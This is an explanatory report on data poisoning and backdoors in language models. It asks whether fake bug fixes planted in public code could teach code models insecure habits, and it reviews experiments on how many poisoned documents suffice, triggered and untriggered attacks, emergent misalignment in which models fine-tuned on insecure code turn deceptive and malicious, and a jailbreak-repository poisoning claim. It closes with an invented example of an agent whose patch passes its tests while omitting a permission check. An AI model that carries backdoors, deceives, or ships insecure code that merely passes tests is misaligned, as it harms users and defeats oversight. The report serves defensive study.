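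CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published *AI Data Security* in May 2025 with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies recommend that organisations use trusted sources, keep provenance records, verify data with checksums and digitally sign changes to datasets. They also recommend looking for anomalies and filtering the data before training. They discuss the tampering with web-scale datasets that Carlini and colleagues had warned about.

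Checksums can't detect fake bug fixes that were already insecure when the checksum was calculated, so the most relevant advice is to examine and filter the data. That advice doesn't specify how many insecure fixes a filter should catch or how many legitimate ones it can acceptably remove.

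## How much poisoned data it takes to change a model

The number of fake bug fixes a filter can safely miss depends on how many it takes to change a model. Researchers used to express the amount of poisoned data needed as a percentage of the training data. The largest experiment so far, which produced the often-quoted figure of 250 documents, found that the success of a simple backdoor depends on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their percentage of the training data.

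### The percentage assumption

In 2024 Yiming Zhang and colleagues showed that an attacker who controlled 0.1% of the pretraining data could plant several kinds of backdoor. They trained models of various sizes, all on the same amount of text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers normally train larger models on more text. Under a common rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 600 million parameters trains on 12 billion tokens and one with 13 billion parameters trains on 260 billion.

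If an attacker always had to poison 0.1% of the training data, they would need 12 million poisoned tokens for the smaller model and 260 million for the larger. The poisoned documents in the 2025 experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, so that would be about 7,000 documents for the smaller model and 155,000 for the larger. Larger models would then be safer simply because their developers collect more data. Anthropic, which took part in the experiment, considers it unrealistic to assume that attackers could supply so much poisoned data.

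### 250 documents at every size

Souly and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the training data. They trained every size on the usual 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. This made 24 combinations, and they trained each one three times with different random seeds, for 72 models in total.

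The backdoor made a model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. An attacker would gain little from this, but it's easy to measure in a model that has had no post-training. The researchers had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how hard text is to predict, and it is very high for random text. An increase of more than 50 with the trigger meant that the text had clearly degraded.

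The backdoor failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. In Anthropic's published charts, the smallest model was the least affected, with an increase of about 240, while the increases for the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models ended between 400 and 500. Training on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model did not protect the largest models.

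The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens (250 × 1,680), or 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens. That share is roughly 600 times smaller than the 0.1% in the earlier study. The same documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data.

Larger models learn more from each example, which might have cancelled out the diluting effect of their extra clean text in the comparison between model sizes. The runs with half and double the usual data help rule out this explanation, because they changed the amount of clean text but not the model's size, and the backdoor still appeared after roughly the same number of poisoned documents. However, those runs cover only a fourfold difference in clean text.

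The charts also suggest that the runs with 100 poisoned documents ended just before the backdoor would have appeared. In the runs with more poison, the two largest models started producing gibberish after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and the smaller ones after somewhere between 100 and 250. The figure of 250 was the middle of the three amounts tested, not an exact threshold.

### Language switching and fine-tuning

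Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. To save computing power, they used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers had published copies from many points in training. They took a copy from halfway through and continued training it with poison rates from 0.1% to 5%. The backdoor worked about as often at each rate once the models had processed the same number of poisoned samples, even though the models trained at the lowest rates had by then processed far more clean text.

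Another test started from copies of the model saved about a quarter of the way through training, halfway through, and almost at the end. All three learned the backdoor after four training steps on only poisoned data, so how much clean text they had already processed made no visible difference.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight assistant, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples needed barely changed when the total data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, the language-switching backdoor needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass an 80% success rate, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

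"Near-constant" is more accurate than "constant." For the Llama results, the researchers fitted the formula

success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^b),

where n is the total number of examples and b is the number of poisoned ones. According to this formula, going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples adds only three or four to the number of poisoned examples needed for a given success rate. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit about as well, so it would be rash to extend this one to datasets of a very different size.

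The training settings had a larger effect. In one set of tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number of poisoned examples needed for an 80% success rate ranged from 20 to 90 depending on the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. The developer chooses the learning rate, so there is no fixed number of examples that an attack needs.

The makeup of the training sets in the Llama experiment is especially relevant to fake bug fixes. They contained harmless requests with ordinary answers, harmful requests with refusals, and harmful requests that included the trigger and had harmful answers. The researchers always used as many refusals as poisoned examples, and they enlarged the dataset a hundredfold by adding harmless requests. The experiment shows that adding unrelated examples did little to weaken the effect of the poisoned ones, but it doesn't show what a hundred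 times as many refusals would have done.

### Training steps that contain poison

A model is trained in steps, each of which processes a batch of samples and then adjusts the model's parameters once. Souly and colleagues noticed that when they put more poisoned samples in each batch, the model needed more of them in total to learn the backdoor. They suggest that learning the backdoor depends on the number of steps that contain poison. Ten poisoned samples spread across ten batches affect ten adjustments, instead of the one they would affect in a single batch.

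This would help to explain why clean text made so little difference. Adding clean documents makes training longer, but 250 poisoned documents scattered at random still fall into about the same number of steps. The steps in between contain no trigger, so they give the model no direct reason to respond to it differently. (They can still weaken a backdoor slowly, which is a question for the section on later training.)

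The number of steps can't be the whole explanation. Pythia learned to switch languages in four steps when every sample was poisoned, which amounted to about 4,100 poisoned samples at 1,024 per batch. In the pretraining runs, 100 poisoned documents had no effect, though they were presumably spread over far more than four steps. The amount of poison in each step probably matters too, although the comparison is rough because the two experiments used different backdoors. Souly and colleagues present their explanation as a hypothesis that needs more research.

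### Larger models and harder behaviours

*Gaperon* (2025) extends the evidence to a model almost twice as large. It trained a family of French and English models and deliberately put harmless triggers into their pretraining data that made them switch to French or German. The triggers worked more than 89% of the time in the model with 1.5 billion parameters and more than 98% of the time in those with 8 billion and 24 billion. *Gaperon* included the triggers for other researchers to study and didn't look for the smallest amount of poison that works. Its results suggest that larger models are no harder to poison, but it didn't test whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant as models grow.

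*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives evidence that the number of poisoned samples needed stays constant as the dataset grows, but for a different kind of attack, meant to make a fine-tuned model reveal its training data. As the dataset grew from 2,500 to 10,000 examples, 100 poisoned samples consistently let an attacker extract 6.5% to 7.5% of the data almost word for word from one model and 6.0% to 6.3% from another. For a third model, 50 poisoned samples worked about as well as 100.

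The figure of 250 did not apply to a harder behaviour. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models from scratch and turned them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. They tried to plant a backdoor that would make the agent run a harmful command when it encountered a trigger. The table shows the share of test prompts for which at least one of 32 attempts produced the command at the end of training. Where the researchers tested two triggers, it gives the higher result.

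| Poisoned documents | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2,500 | 0.1% | 0% | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |

Each result comes from a single training run, which may be why the last row is erratic. The researchers repeated their main experiment three times with poison making up 0.1% of the data, or roughly 500,000 documents for the largest model. On average, that model ran the harmful command on 10.5% of prompts with one trigger and 92.7% with the other.

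These results don't contradict those of Souly and colleagues, who measured gibberish output during pretraining. Hu and colleagues tested a more complicated behaviour, and did so after clean post-training, which may have weakened the backdoor. Their runs show that 250 documents aren't enough for every backdoor, even in a small model, but can't show how much each of these differences contributed.

Theoretical work also suggests that the percentage of poisoned data still matters a little. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) analyses a very simple model that sorts inputs into two classes. It calculates how much a trigger must change the input (its strength) when poison makes up a given fraction of the data. If the model can only weigh fixed features, the required strength is proportional to the fraction to the power of −1/2, so cutting the fraction a hundredfold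 requires a trigger ten times as strong. If the model can learn a new feature that detects the trigger, the exponent is −1/4, and the same cut requires a trigger only about 3.2 times as strong.

This fits the observation that modern networks, which do learn new features, need very little poison. It also implies that a backdoor with a fixed trigger should eventually fail if the fraction of poisoned data keeps shrinking. But it isn't obvious what trigger strength would mean for a phrase, so we can't use the calculation to find that point for a language model.

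### Competition from honest code

Poison with a rare trigger has almost no competition in the training data, while an insecure habit competes with every honest example of the same task. A simple calculation shows how much difference this can make. Suppose a model just reproduced the frequencies in its training data. If k planted examples did a task one way and n honest examples did it another way, the model would choose the planted way in

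k / (k + n)

of cases. For a prompt with a rare trigger, n is close to zero, so the result is close to 1 whatever the size of the dataset. For an ordinary task, n usually grows along with the dataset. With 250 planted examples, the result would be 20% against 1,000 honest ones and about 0.25% against 100,000. If the number of honest examples doubles, the attacker has to double the planted ones to keep the same share.

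The old assumption that the percentage of poisoned data matters may therefore be roughly right for insecure habits, but the relevant percentage is of the examples of one task, not of the whole dataset. Nobody outside the company that trains a model can easily count those examples. Real models also do more than reproduce frequencies, and some honest examples contain the same weakness by mistake, so the formula can't give a number for code.

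Insecure code is also harder to learn than gibberish. Any random text counts as gibberish, so the model doesn't have to adapt it to the prompt. A fake bug fix has to teach a model to write code that suits the program and works properly but leaves out something important. Anthropic says it's unclear whether its result applies to more complex behaviours such as backdoored code, which earlier work had found harder to achieve than gibberish. The count of 250 can't be carried over to fake fixes, because it comes from an experiment with a much easier output and almost no competition.

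Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave 59.0% of the probability to the correct solution and divided the rest among the possible wrong ones. When the errors followed one consistent rule, the correct solution got only 48.8%, or 49.3% when the solutions were equally long, which is close to the even split in the training data.

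The model slightly favoured correct solutions when the errors were random, but usually not when they were consistent, though it did favour them in one experiment with a different consistent rule. Planted fixes that all leave out the same check would resemble consistent errors, so training alone might not filter them out. But these experiments used equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, whereas real fixes would probably far outnumber fake ones.

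More clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of itself that had been told to answer in German. Every request for a list contained the same name, the trigger. The fine-tuned model never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists requested without the name to the training data, the model answered in German 72% of the time if a prompt contained the name, and never otherwise.

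They suggest that, without the clean lists, the model could have linked German to either the name or the task of writing numbers. The clean lists ruled out the task alone, which left the name. In the German experiment, general instruction data unrelated to number lists didn't have this effect. The backdoor also needed at least about 500 poisoned examples, regardless of how many clean ones were added.

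This result matters mainly for testing suspicious data, because a developer who trains a model on the suspicious samples alone might see no effect and wrongly conclude that they are harmless. The result doesn't suggest that unpoisoned code would strengthen an insecure habit that has no trigger, because the clean lists worked by drawing attention to the trigger.

Clarke and colleagues also cite studies in which clean data reduced the effect of poisoned data. In one study, a backdoor failed when poisoned examples made up less than about 5% of the preference data, the comparisons between answers that developers use to train an assistant. So a small number of poisoned examples isn't always enough, even with a trigger.

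### Poisoning without a trigger

If the competition argument is right, poison without a trigger should work less well when the rest of the training data strongly supports the opposite behavior. Several studies have measured this kind of poisoning, but none of them used code.

Graf and colleagues, whose planted text favoured one company over a rival, reported the amount of poison as a percentage of tokens. They gave each model about 40 tokens per parameter, so the percentage and the model's size give a rough count of the poisoned tokens it received. The table shows some of their results before instruction training, ordered by that count. The shift is how much more often the model preferred the favoured company than a clean model of the same size did.

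| Model's parameters | Share of tokens poisoned | Approximate poisoned tokens | Shift in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | 26,000 | 3.0 |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | 11.2 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 5.2 million | 18.7 |
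| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 52 million | 19.0 |

The number of poisoned tokens predicts the size of the shift much better than the percentage of training data poisoned. The smallest model at 0.1% poisoned data and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.01% received similar numbers of poisoned tokens and shifted by similar amounts. This is evidence against the view that backdoors are the only effect of poisoning that depends on the count rather than the percentage.

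This result is still compatible with the competition argument. The clean models preferred the favoured company between 52% and 55% of the time, so they had almost no existing preference for the poison to overcome. However much web text the models were trained on, it probably contained few direct comparisons between, say, Boeing and Airbus. Secure ways of doing a common programming task should appear much more often in training data. Larger models may also have learned more from each planted example, and these runs can't separate that from the effect of having more poison.

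False facts usually contradict something the model has already learned. *Believe It or Not* (2025) trained models on invented documents that presented false facts as true. A model typically needed 2,000 to 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each before it started to treat a false fact as true, and less plausible facts required more.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports a more gradual effect for 40 false facts in Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model. The rate at which the model accepted them rose from 8% with one document per fact to 28% with 100, but only to 32% with 500. The two studies used different facts and tests, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. In both, though, the effect depended on more than the number of documents. The other study found that implausible facts needed more of them.

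General damage to a model's quality also seems to increase gradually. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the pretraining data and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed a power law,

Δ ≈ C × ε^a,

where ε is the fraction of poisoned data, and C and a are fitted constants. The researchers prove that if the training objective varies smoothly with ε, a should normally be 2, so halving the poison would cut the damage to a quarter. In their experiments, a wasn't a whole number, and it changed with the size of the model and the length of training.

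They explain this with a simplified model in which rare, extreme examples carry useful information. Limiting the influence of these examples makes a learner harder to poison but loses some of that information. The exponent depends on how common extreme examples are and on how much data there is. In one case their formulas cover, cutting the poison rate tenfold reduces the damage about 32-fold if data is plentiful relative to the model's size, but only about 4.6-fold if it isn't.

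Halder and colleagues state their law in terms of the percentage of poisoned tokens, but their experiments don't show that the percentage matters more than the number. They compared models trained on about the same amount of data, so doubling the percentage also roughly doubles the number of poisoned tokens. To separate the two, an experiment has to vary the amount of clean data while keeping the amount of poison fixed, as Souly and colleagues did. For fake bug fixes, the added clean data would have to include honest examples of the same programming task, because adding unrelated text wouldn't test the competition that matters most, between honest and poisoned examples of that task.

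## What poisoning experiments on code models have found

Researchers have been poisoning code models since at least 2020. Most of their experiments try to make a model write insecure code for an ordinary programming task, so the poisoned examples have to compete with clean examples of the same task. The poisoning often works when researchers put the poisoned examples into the training data themselves. No one seems to have published an experiment that used fake bug fixes collected from public projects.

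### Insecure suggestions in autocompletion

In *You Autocomplete Me* (2021), Schuster, Song and colleagues attacked two autocompletion models, which suggest how to continue the code a programmer is typing. One was based on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model with just over 100 million parameters. The other, Pythia, had an older design and is unrelated to the later language model of the same name. Both learned from the Python code in 2,800 of GitHub's most-starred repositories.

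The researchers wanted the models to recommend an insecure option whenever a programmer had to choose certain security settings. They call the places in the code where these choices come up "triggers", but programmers write such code in their normal work, so most of the attacks count as untriggered poisoning in the sense used here.

The researchers tried two kinds of attack. For model poisoning, they fine-tuned a finished model on their own files, which someone who only publishes bug fixes can't do. For data poisoning, they added the files to the training data and trained a model from scratch, which is closer to what a fake bug fix would have to achieve. The table shows each model's average confidence in the insecure option when the attack targeted all users.

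| Model and setting | Before | After model poisoning | After data poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, encryption | 7.8% | 100.0% | 88.2% |
| GPT-2, secure connections | 21.4% | 91.5% | 60.9% |
| GPT-2, passwords | 8.0% | 100.0% | 24.5% |
| Pythia, encryption | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Pythia, secure connections | 0.0% | 87.6% | 36.9% |

Schuster and colleagues summarise their model-poisoning results as a rise from 0–20% to 30–100% in almost all cases. These published figures replace the 30–60% given in their 2020 preprint. Data poisoning was weaker in every row of the table, but in most rows it still made the insecure option the model's usual first suggestion.

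Neither attack did much harm to ordinary performance. The correct completion was among GPT-2's top five suggestions 92.7% of the time before the attacks, usually about 92% after model poisoning, and 92.6% to 92.9% after data poisoning. A narrower test showed some damage that a developer would have missed by looking only at the overall score. When the researchers asked data-poisoned models to predict other, harmless uses of the same two security libraries, average accuracy fell from 41% to 29% for one library and from 60% to 50% for the other.

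The data-poisoning results also changed a lot between the preprint and the published version. In the preprint, poisoning GPT-2 made the insecure connection setting slightly less likely to be the first suggestion (2.8% of tests before and 0.8% after). In the published version, poisoning raised that rate from 2.2% to 90.5%. Both versions used 800 planted examples of the insecure choice but selected the training files somewhat differently, and it isn't clear which change mattered. An attacker who can't rerun the training can't tell which result to expect.

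The conditions also favoured the attack. The preprint gives an average of 89 files per repository, so the training data probably had about 250,000 files, and the 800 planted files would be around 0.3% of them. But only 2% of the repositories, or about 56, contained any code that chose an encryption mode, so the planted examples of that choice may well have outnumbered the genuine ones. A current model trains on far more public code, which would include many more genuine examples of the same choice.

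### Fine-tuning small models on poisoned code

Two studies from 2023 poisoned only the fine-tuning data. Both used models that are now very old and small, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

In *Vulnerabilities in AI Code Generators*, Cotroneo, Improta and colleagues (2023) used about 690 training examples, each pairing an English description with a short piece of Python. In some examples, they replaced the secure code with an insecure equivalent and left the description unchanged. Two of their three models, CodeBERT and CodeT5+ (220 million parameters), had already been pretrained on code. The third, Seq2Seq, was trained from scratch.

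With 20 poisoned examples, or 2.9% of the data, the pretrained models wrote insecure code in 12% to 41% of the relevant tests, depending on the model and the type of weakness. Seq2Seq did so in 6% to 9%. With up to 40 poisoned examples, just under 6% of the data, the highest rate was about 81%. Without poison, none of the three models wrote insecure code in these tests, so the attack success rates need no baseline correction.

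However, each rate comes from only 33 or 34 test descriptions. The 41% is 14 out of 34, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 26% to 58%.

The attack had no statistically detectable effect on the quality of the pretrained models' code. But Cotroneo and colleagues measured quality by comparing the text of each answer with a reference solution, without running either. Insecure code often differs from secure code by only a word or two, which would hardly change the score. Unchanged scores are therefore weaker evidence that the attack is stealthy than working programs would be.

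In *TrojanPuzzle* (2023), Aghakhani, Manoel and colleagues fine-tuned CodeGen models on 80,000 Python files, of which 160 (0.2%) were poisoned. They compared a simple attack with two designed to be harder for a filter to find. The table gives the average share of test prompts for which the model produced the insecure code at least once in ten attempts.

| Model and fine-tuning data | Simple attack | Hardest attack to filter |
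|---|---|---|
| 350 million parameters, 80,000 files | 41.9% | 20.4% |
| 350 million parameters, 160,000 files | 36.3% | 20.0% |
| 2.7 billion parameters, 80,000 files | 35.4% | 18.5% |

Before fine-tuning, the smaller model produced insecure code at least once in ten attempts on about 4% of the prompts on average. The increase is therefore large, though a user who asked only once would see the insecure code less often than the rates in the table.

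The second row helps show whether the number of poisoned files matters more than their percentage. The researchers doubled the fine-tuning data but kept the same 160 poisoned files, which halved the poisoned share to 0.1%. The attack's success fell only slightly. The added files were a random sample of public Python code, so the number of honest examples of the targeted tasks should have roughly doubled too. This is some evidence that competition from honest code matters less than a simple count of examples would predict. However, even 160,000 random files may have included few relevant examples, and the count excludes everything the model had seen in pretraining.

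More training on the poisoned data didn't make the attacks stronger. In one trial, the simple attack's success rate within ten attempts dropped from 72.5% after two passes through the poisoned data to 45% after ten passes. *TrojanPuzzle* doesn't offer a firm explanation for the drop. The result suggests that the number of poisoned files alone isn't enough to predict how well an attack will work.

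The poisoned models performed about as well on ordinary tasks as they had before fine-tuning. However, the smaller ones solved only around 5% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, at the first attempt. That score is low by current standards, and the test could hardly have revealed a subtle loss of skill in such weak models. The experiment therefore shows how to corrupt a model that could rarely write a correct function even before it was poisoned.

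### The proposal to reverse code repair

The closest published idea to a fake bug fix is in Improta's *Poisoning Programs by Un-Repairing Code* (2024). A code-repair model learns to fix faulty programs from pairs of faulty and corrected code. Improta proposes using such pairs in reverse to generate insecure examples from sound code.

Improta's position paper reports no results. It proposes an evaluation across several programming languages that would compare three cases: training a model entirely on poisoned data, poisoning only its pretraining, and poisoning only its fine-tuning. Improta also planned to check whether a web crawler would collect and keep the poisoned samples, which would have covered some of the steps that other experiments assume. The paper leaves this testing to future work.

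The poisoned examples in the plan would pair a task description with insecure code, so carrying out the plan wouldn't quite test fake bug fixes. A fake bug fix has a faulty version, a new version and an explanation of why the new one is better, and a model trained on pull requests may learn from all three. The model could learn a bad way to repair one kind of fault while still writing new code securely, or the reverse. None of the experiments described so far measures repairing code and writing new code separately.

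Sun and colleagues did poison a dataset of real bug fixes to test their screening method, but their attacks used triggers.

### Newer and larger models

In *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026) repeated four earlier attacks, including those from *TrojanPuzzle*, on newer models. They fine-tuned 84 poisoned models with about 7 billion parameters, based on CodeLlama, Qwen2.5-Coder and StarCoder2, and six with 14 to 34 billion. They poisoned between 1% and 5% of the fine-tuning data. Some attacks used triggers, while others relied only on an ordinary programming task.

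To test a detection method, they gave the 84 smaller models the first token of the planted code and looked at how the models continued. The method recovered the complete insecure pattern from 82 of them. This suggests that nearly all the models had learned the pattern, but they may seldom produce it without that first token. The poisoned share was also 5 to 25 times as high as in *TrojanPuzzle*, so the results don't show that newer models are equally sensitive to small amounts of poison.

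*Poison with Style*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, found that a poisoned code model could write code with one kind of weakness in 95% of triggered tests while losing less than 5% on standard benchmarks. The experiment used model poisoning, as did the stronger of the two attacks in the 2021 study.

The agents that Hu and colleagues trained are a more realistic case, because only the pretraining data was poisoned and the post-training data was clean. With 0.1% poison, the trigger that worked on 92.7% of prompts for the largest model worked on 51.9% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 13.1% for the smallest. *TrojanPuzzle* had found that its attack worked slightly less often on larger models. The two experiments differ in too many ways to explain why their results disagree, but they give little support to the hope that larger models resist poison better.

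Hu and colleagues also trained models without poison as controls, and these never gave the harmful command, even when the trigger was present. After pretraining, the 4-billion-parameter models trained with poison averaged 58.5% on five general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% without poison. At the end of training, the poisoned models were also about as good as the clean one at choosing ordinary commands.

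These results are evidence that poisoned pretraining data can affect more than toy models. But giving a fixed command in response to a trigger is different from producing insecure code that fits whatever program the user is writing. The poisoned documents were also general text written for the experiment, and the researchers inserted them directly into the training data.

### Misbehaviour beyond code

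In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning models to write insecure code when users hadn't asked for it can also change how the models behave outside programming. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), the models gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and expressed harmful preferences in unrelated conversations. Researchers call this emergent misalignment because the training examples contained only code.

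The effect seems to depend on what the insecure code implies about the writer's intentions. Models trained on secure code didn't show it, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for a harmless educational purpose. A fake bug fix would resemble the original examples more than the educational ones, since its author presents insecure code as helpful to the user.

According to *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), the original work reported that about 20% of GPT-4o's answers and about 50% of the newer GPT-4.1's were misaligned. The researchers had selected the questions to bring out bad behaviour, so these rates don't measure how often the models give harmful answers in everyday use. The original work also found the effect in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight code model.

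Later work has mostly reproduced the effect in large models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and found more misalignment on all six of its tests. Deception rose by 23.1 percentage points, while misalignment on the paper's own general test rose by 13.4 points. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that alignment scores fell in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.5-397B after the same kind of training. Another model scored 30 answers to each of eight open-ended questions.

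Training on insecure code does not always cause emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* cites a study that found none in Qwen3-32B. In the paper's own tests, models that started out better aligned tended to deteriorate more (a correlation of −0.60), although it warns that these models may just be more sensitive to any fine-tuning. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* kept the training data the same and found that how broad the misalignment was depended on whether fine-tuning changed all of a model's parameters or only a small added set.

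One explanation is that models learn a general tendency to misbehave more easily than a narrow rule about code. *Follow the Gradient* cites Wang and colleagues (a different group from the one that poisoned code summarizers), who found that models fine-tuned on different harmful material developed a similar internal representation of misalignment. They argue that this broad solution is more stable than a specific one and fits the training examples better. If so, blocking that representation during training should reduce emergent misalignment. In one experiment, a method based on this idea reduced it about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and sixfold in another model.

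Emergent misalignment would mostly be a nuisance for someone planting fake bug fixes, because a model that becomes hostile in ordinary conversation will attract attention long before anyone reads its code closely. But further training can remove this warning sign. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. With all 10,000, misaligned answers to the standard questions fell to about 0.1%. Some misalignment returned, at a low rate, when the prompts resembled the insecure-code training data.

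The main reason for caution about these results is that the experiments used so much insecure code. *Conditional misalignment* used only insecure examples in the first stage of fine-tuning. Public code already contains many honest mistakes, and models that learn from it don't generally become malicious. A few hundred fake fixes among two million pull requests would be much closer to ordinary public code than to the data in these experiments, so there is no good reason to expect them to cause emergent misalignment.

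### Experimental and real training data

Nearly all these experiments start with poisoned examples already in the training data. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (2025), for example, assumes that attackers can get them there by publishing repositories or submitting pull requests.

The planted code also had to meet fewer requirements than a fake bug fix would. Schuster and colleagues kept the syntax of their files valid but allowed the programs to be broken, since nobody needed to run them. A maintainer would probably reject a fix that broke the program, and a pipeline that runs tests would discard it. To get past both, a fake fix has to repair a real fault in a working program.

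It's also difficult to convert the amounts of poison in these experiments to the scale of Clean-PR, which has two million fixes. If the share of poisoned examples matters, the 0.2% in *TrojanPuzzle* would correspond to about 4,000 fixes, and the 2.9% in Cotroneo and colleagues' experiment to about 58,000. Clean-PR accepts at most 2,000 pull requests from one repository, so 58,000 would have to come from at least 29 repositories. If the number of poisoned examples matters instead, the equivalent amounts would be the 160 files and 20 examples used in those experiments. The 250-document result supports the second possibility for simple backdoors, but neither has been tested at this scale for poison that works without a trigger.

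Most of the researchers fine-tuned a model on the poisoned data and tested it immediately. Public bug fixes usually enter training earlier, before the developer trains the model on a lot of other material. The test tasks also closely matched the planted examples, which was necessary to detect any effect. A real user's request might be only loosely related to a fake fix, and an agent that reads the surrounding project and reviews its own work might correct the weakness.

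An attacker with enough patience could publish fixes for years, which is one advantage over academic groups, who have small budgets and try an attack for a few months.

### No confirmed case in a production model

No published test appears to have traced planted bug fixes from public repositories into a production model. The best-known claim that public GitHub material poisoned a production model is not about planted bug fixes.

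*Poison in the Pipeline*, by Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (February 2025), describes a case they called Basilisk Venom. Pliny had published a GitHub repository of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make models ignore their safety rules. A prompt that mentioned Pliny's work later got DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, to ignore its rules, though the model had not searched the web. Figueroa and Pliny concluded that DeepSeek had trained the model on the repository, and presented this as a real case of data poisoning.

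The conclusion goes further than the evidence. Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator inferred what was in the training data from the model's answers, without examining the data. DeepSeek may well have collected the repository, but the model could also have learned about Pliny from discussions of the jailbreaks on other websites. The prompt also asked the model directly to break its rules, which might have worked without any knowledge of the repository. To separate these explanations, someone would have to compare the model with one trained on the same data minus the repository. The repository also contained jailbreaks, not fake bug fixes, so the episode doesn't show whether fake bug fixes can make a model write insecure code.

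CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) is about insecure code but doesn't provide the missing test either. The security company found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote more vulnerable code when a prompt mentioned certain politically sensitive topics. This behavior looks much like a backdoor, but models can also learn such associations from clean data.

A developer could use harmless code to properly test whether a small number of bug fixes can change a model's habits under realistic training conditions. It could add recognisable fixes to its own copy of the collected data, run its normal screening and training, and measure how often the finished model reproduced them. It could then compare that model with one trained without the added fixes, although the second training run would be expensive for a large model. The test wouldn't cover the publication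 and review of fixes, but it would avoid putting vulnerable code into anyone's software.

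## Whether later training removes planted behaviour and audits find it

A commercial model that has learned from fake bug fixes usually goes through much more training, which may weaken what it learned from them. Its developer or an outside auditor can also examine the model after training ends.

### What later training can do to a habit

Suppose fake bug fixes have taught a model to leave out a permission check in one kind of function. More clean data dilutes the fake examples if it includes functions of that kind with the check in place. Data about other subjects still changes the model's parameters and may slowly weaken the behaviour.

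Examples that contradict the habit should work faster. A developer who trains a model to write secure code doesn't need to know about an attack, because the examples that correct habits learned from honest mistakes should also correct planted ones. But the examples may not help with kinds of weakness they don't cover.

Training by reward helps only if the tests notice the missing check. In a simple model of this training, the push towards including the check is proportional to

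p(1 − p)(R₁ − R₀),

where p is the share of attempts that include the check, R₁ is their average reward, and R₀ is the average reward of the attempts that omit it. If the tests ignore permissions, R₁ and R₀ are equal and the push is zero. The push is also weak when p is close to zero, however good the tests are, because the model produces almost no secure attempts to learn from. If it included the check once in 1,000 attempts, it would have only a 1.6% chance of doing so at least once in 16 tries at an exercise.

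A backdoor avoids this pressure for a different reason. The model never writes the planted code during training unless the exercises happen to contain the trigger, so the tests can't penalise it.

### A patch that passes its tests

In an invented example, a library's website has a page that lists a member's loans. The page crashes for members who have no loans, so a coding agent changes it to show an empty list. Neither version checks who is requesting the page.

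| Test | Old code | Agent's patch | Patch with a permission check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A member with two loans sees both | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| A member with no loans sees an empty list | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| A member who asks for someone else's list gets an error | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The bug report mentions only the crash, so the project's tests may well stop at the second row. Then the agent's patch passes them all, and any member can read what the others have borrowed. The test results would be the same whether the agent had learned the omission from a fake bug fix, learned it from honest mistakes or simply overlooked permissions.

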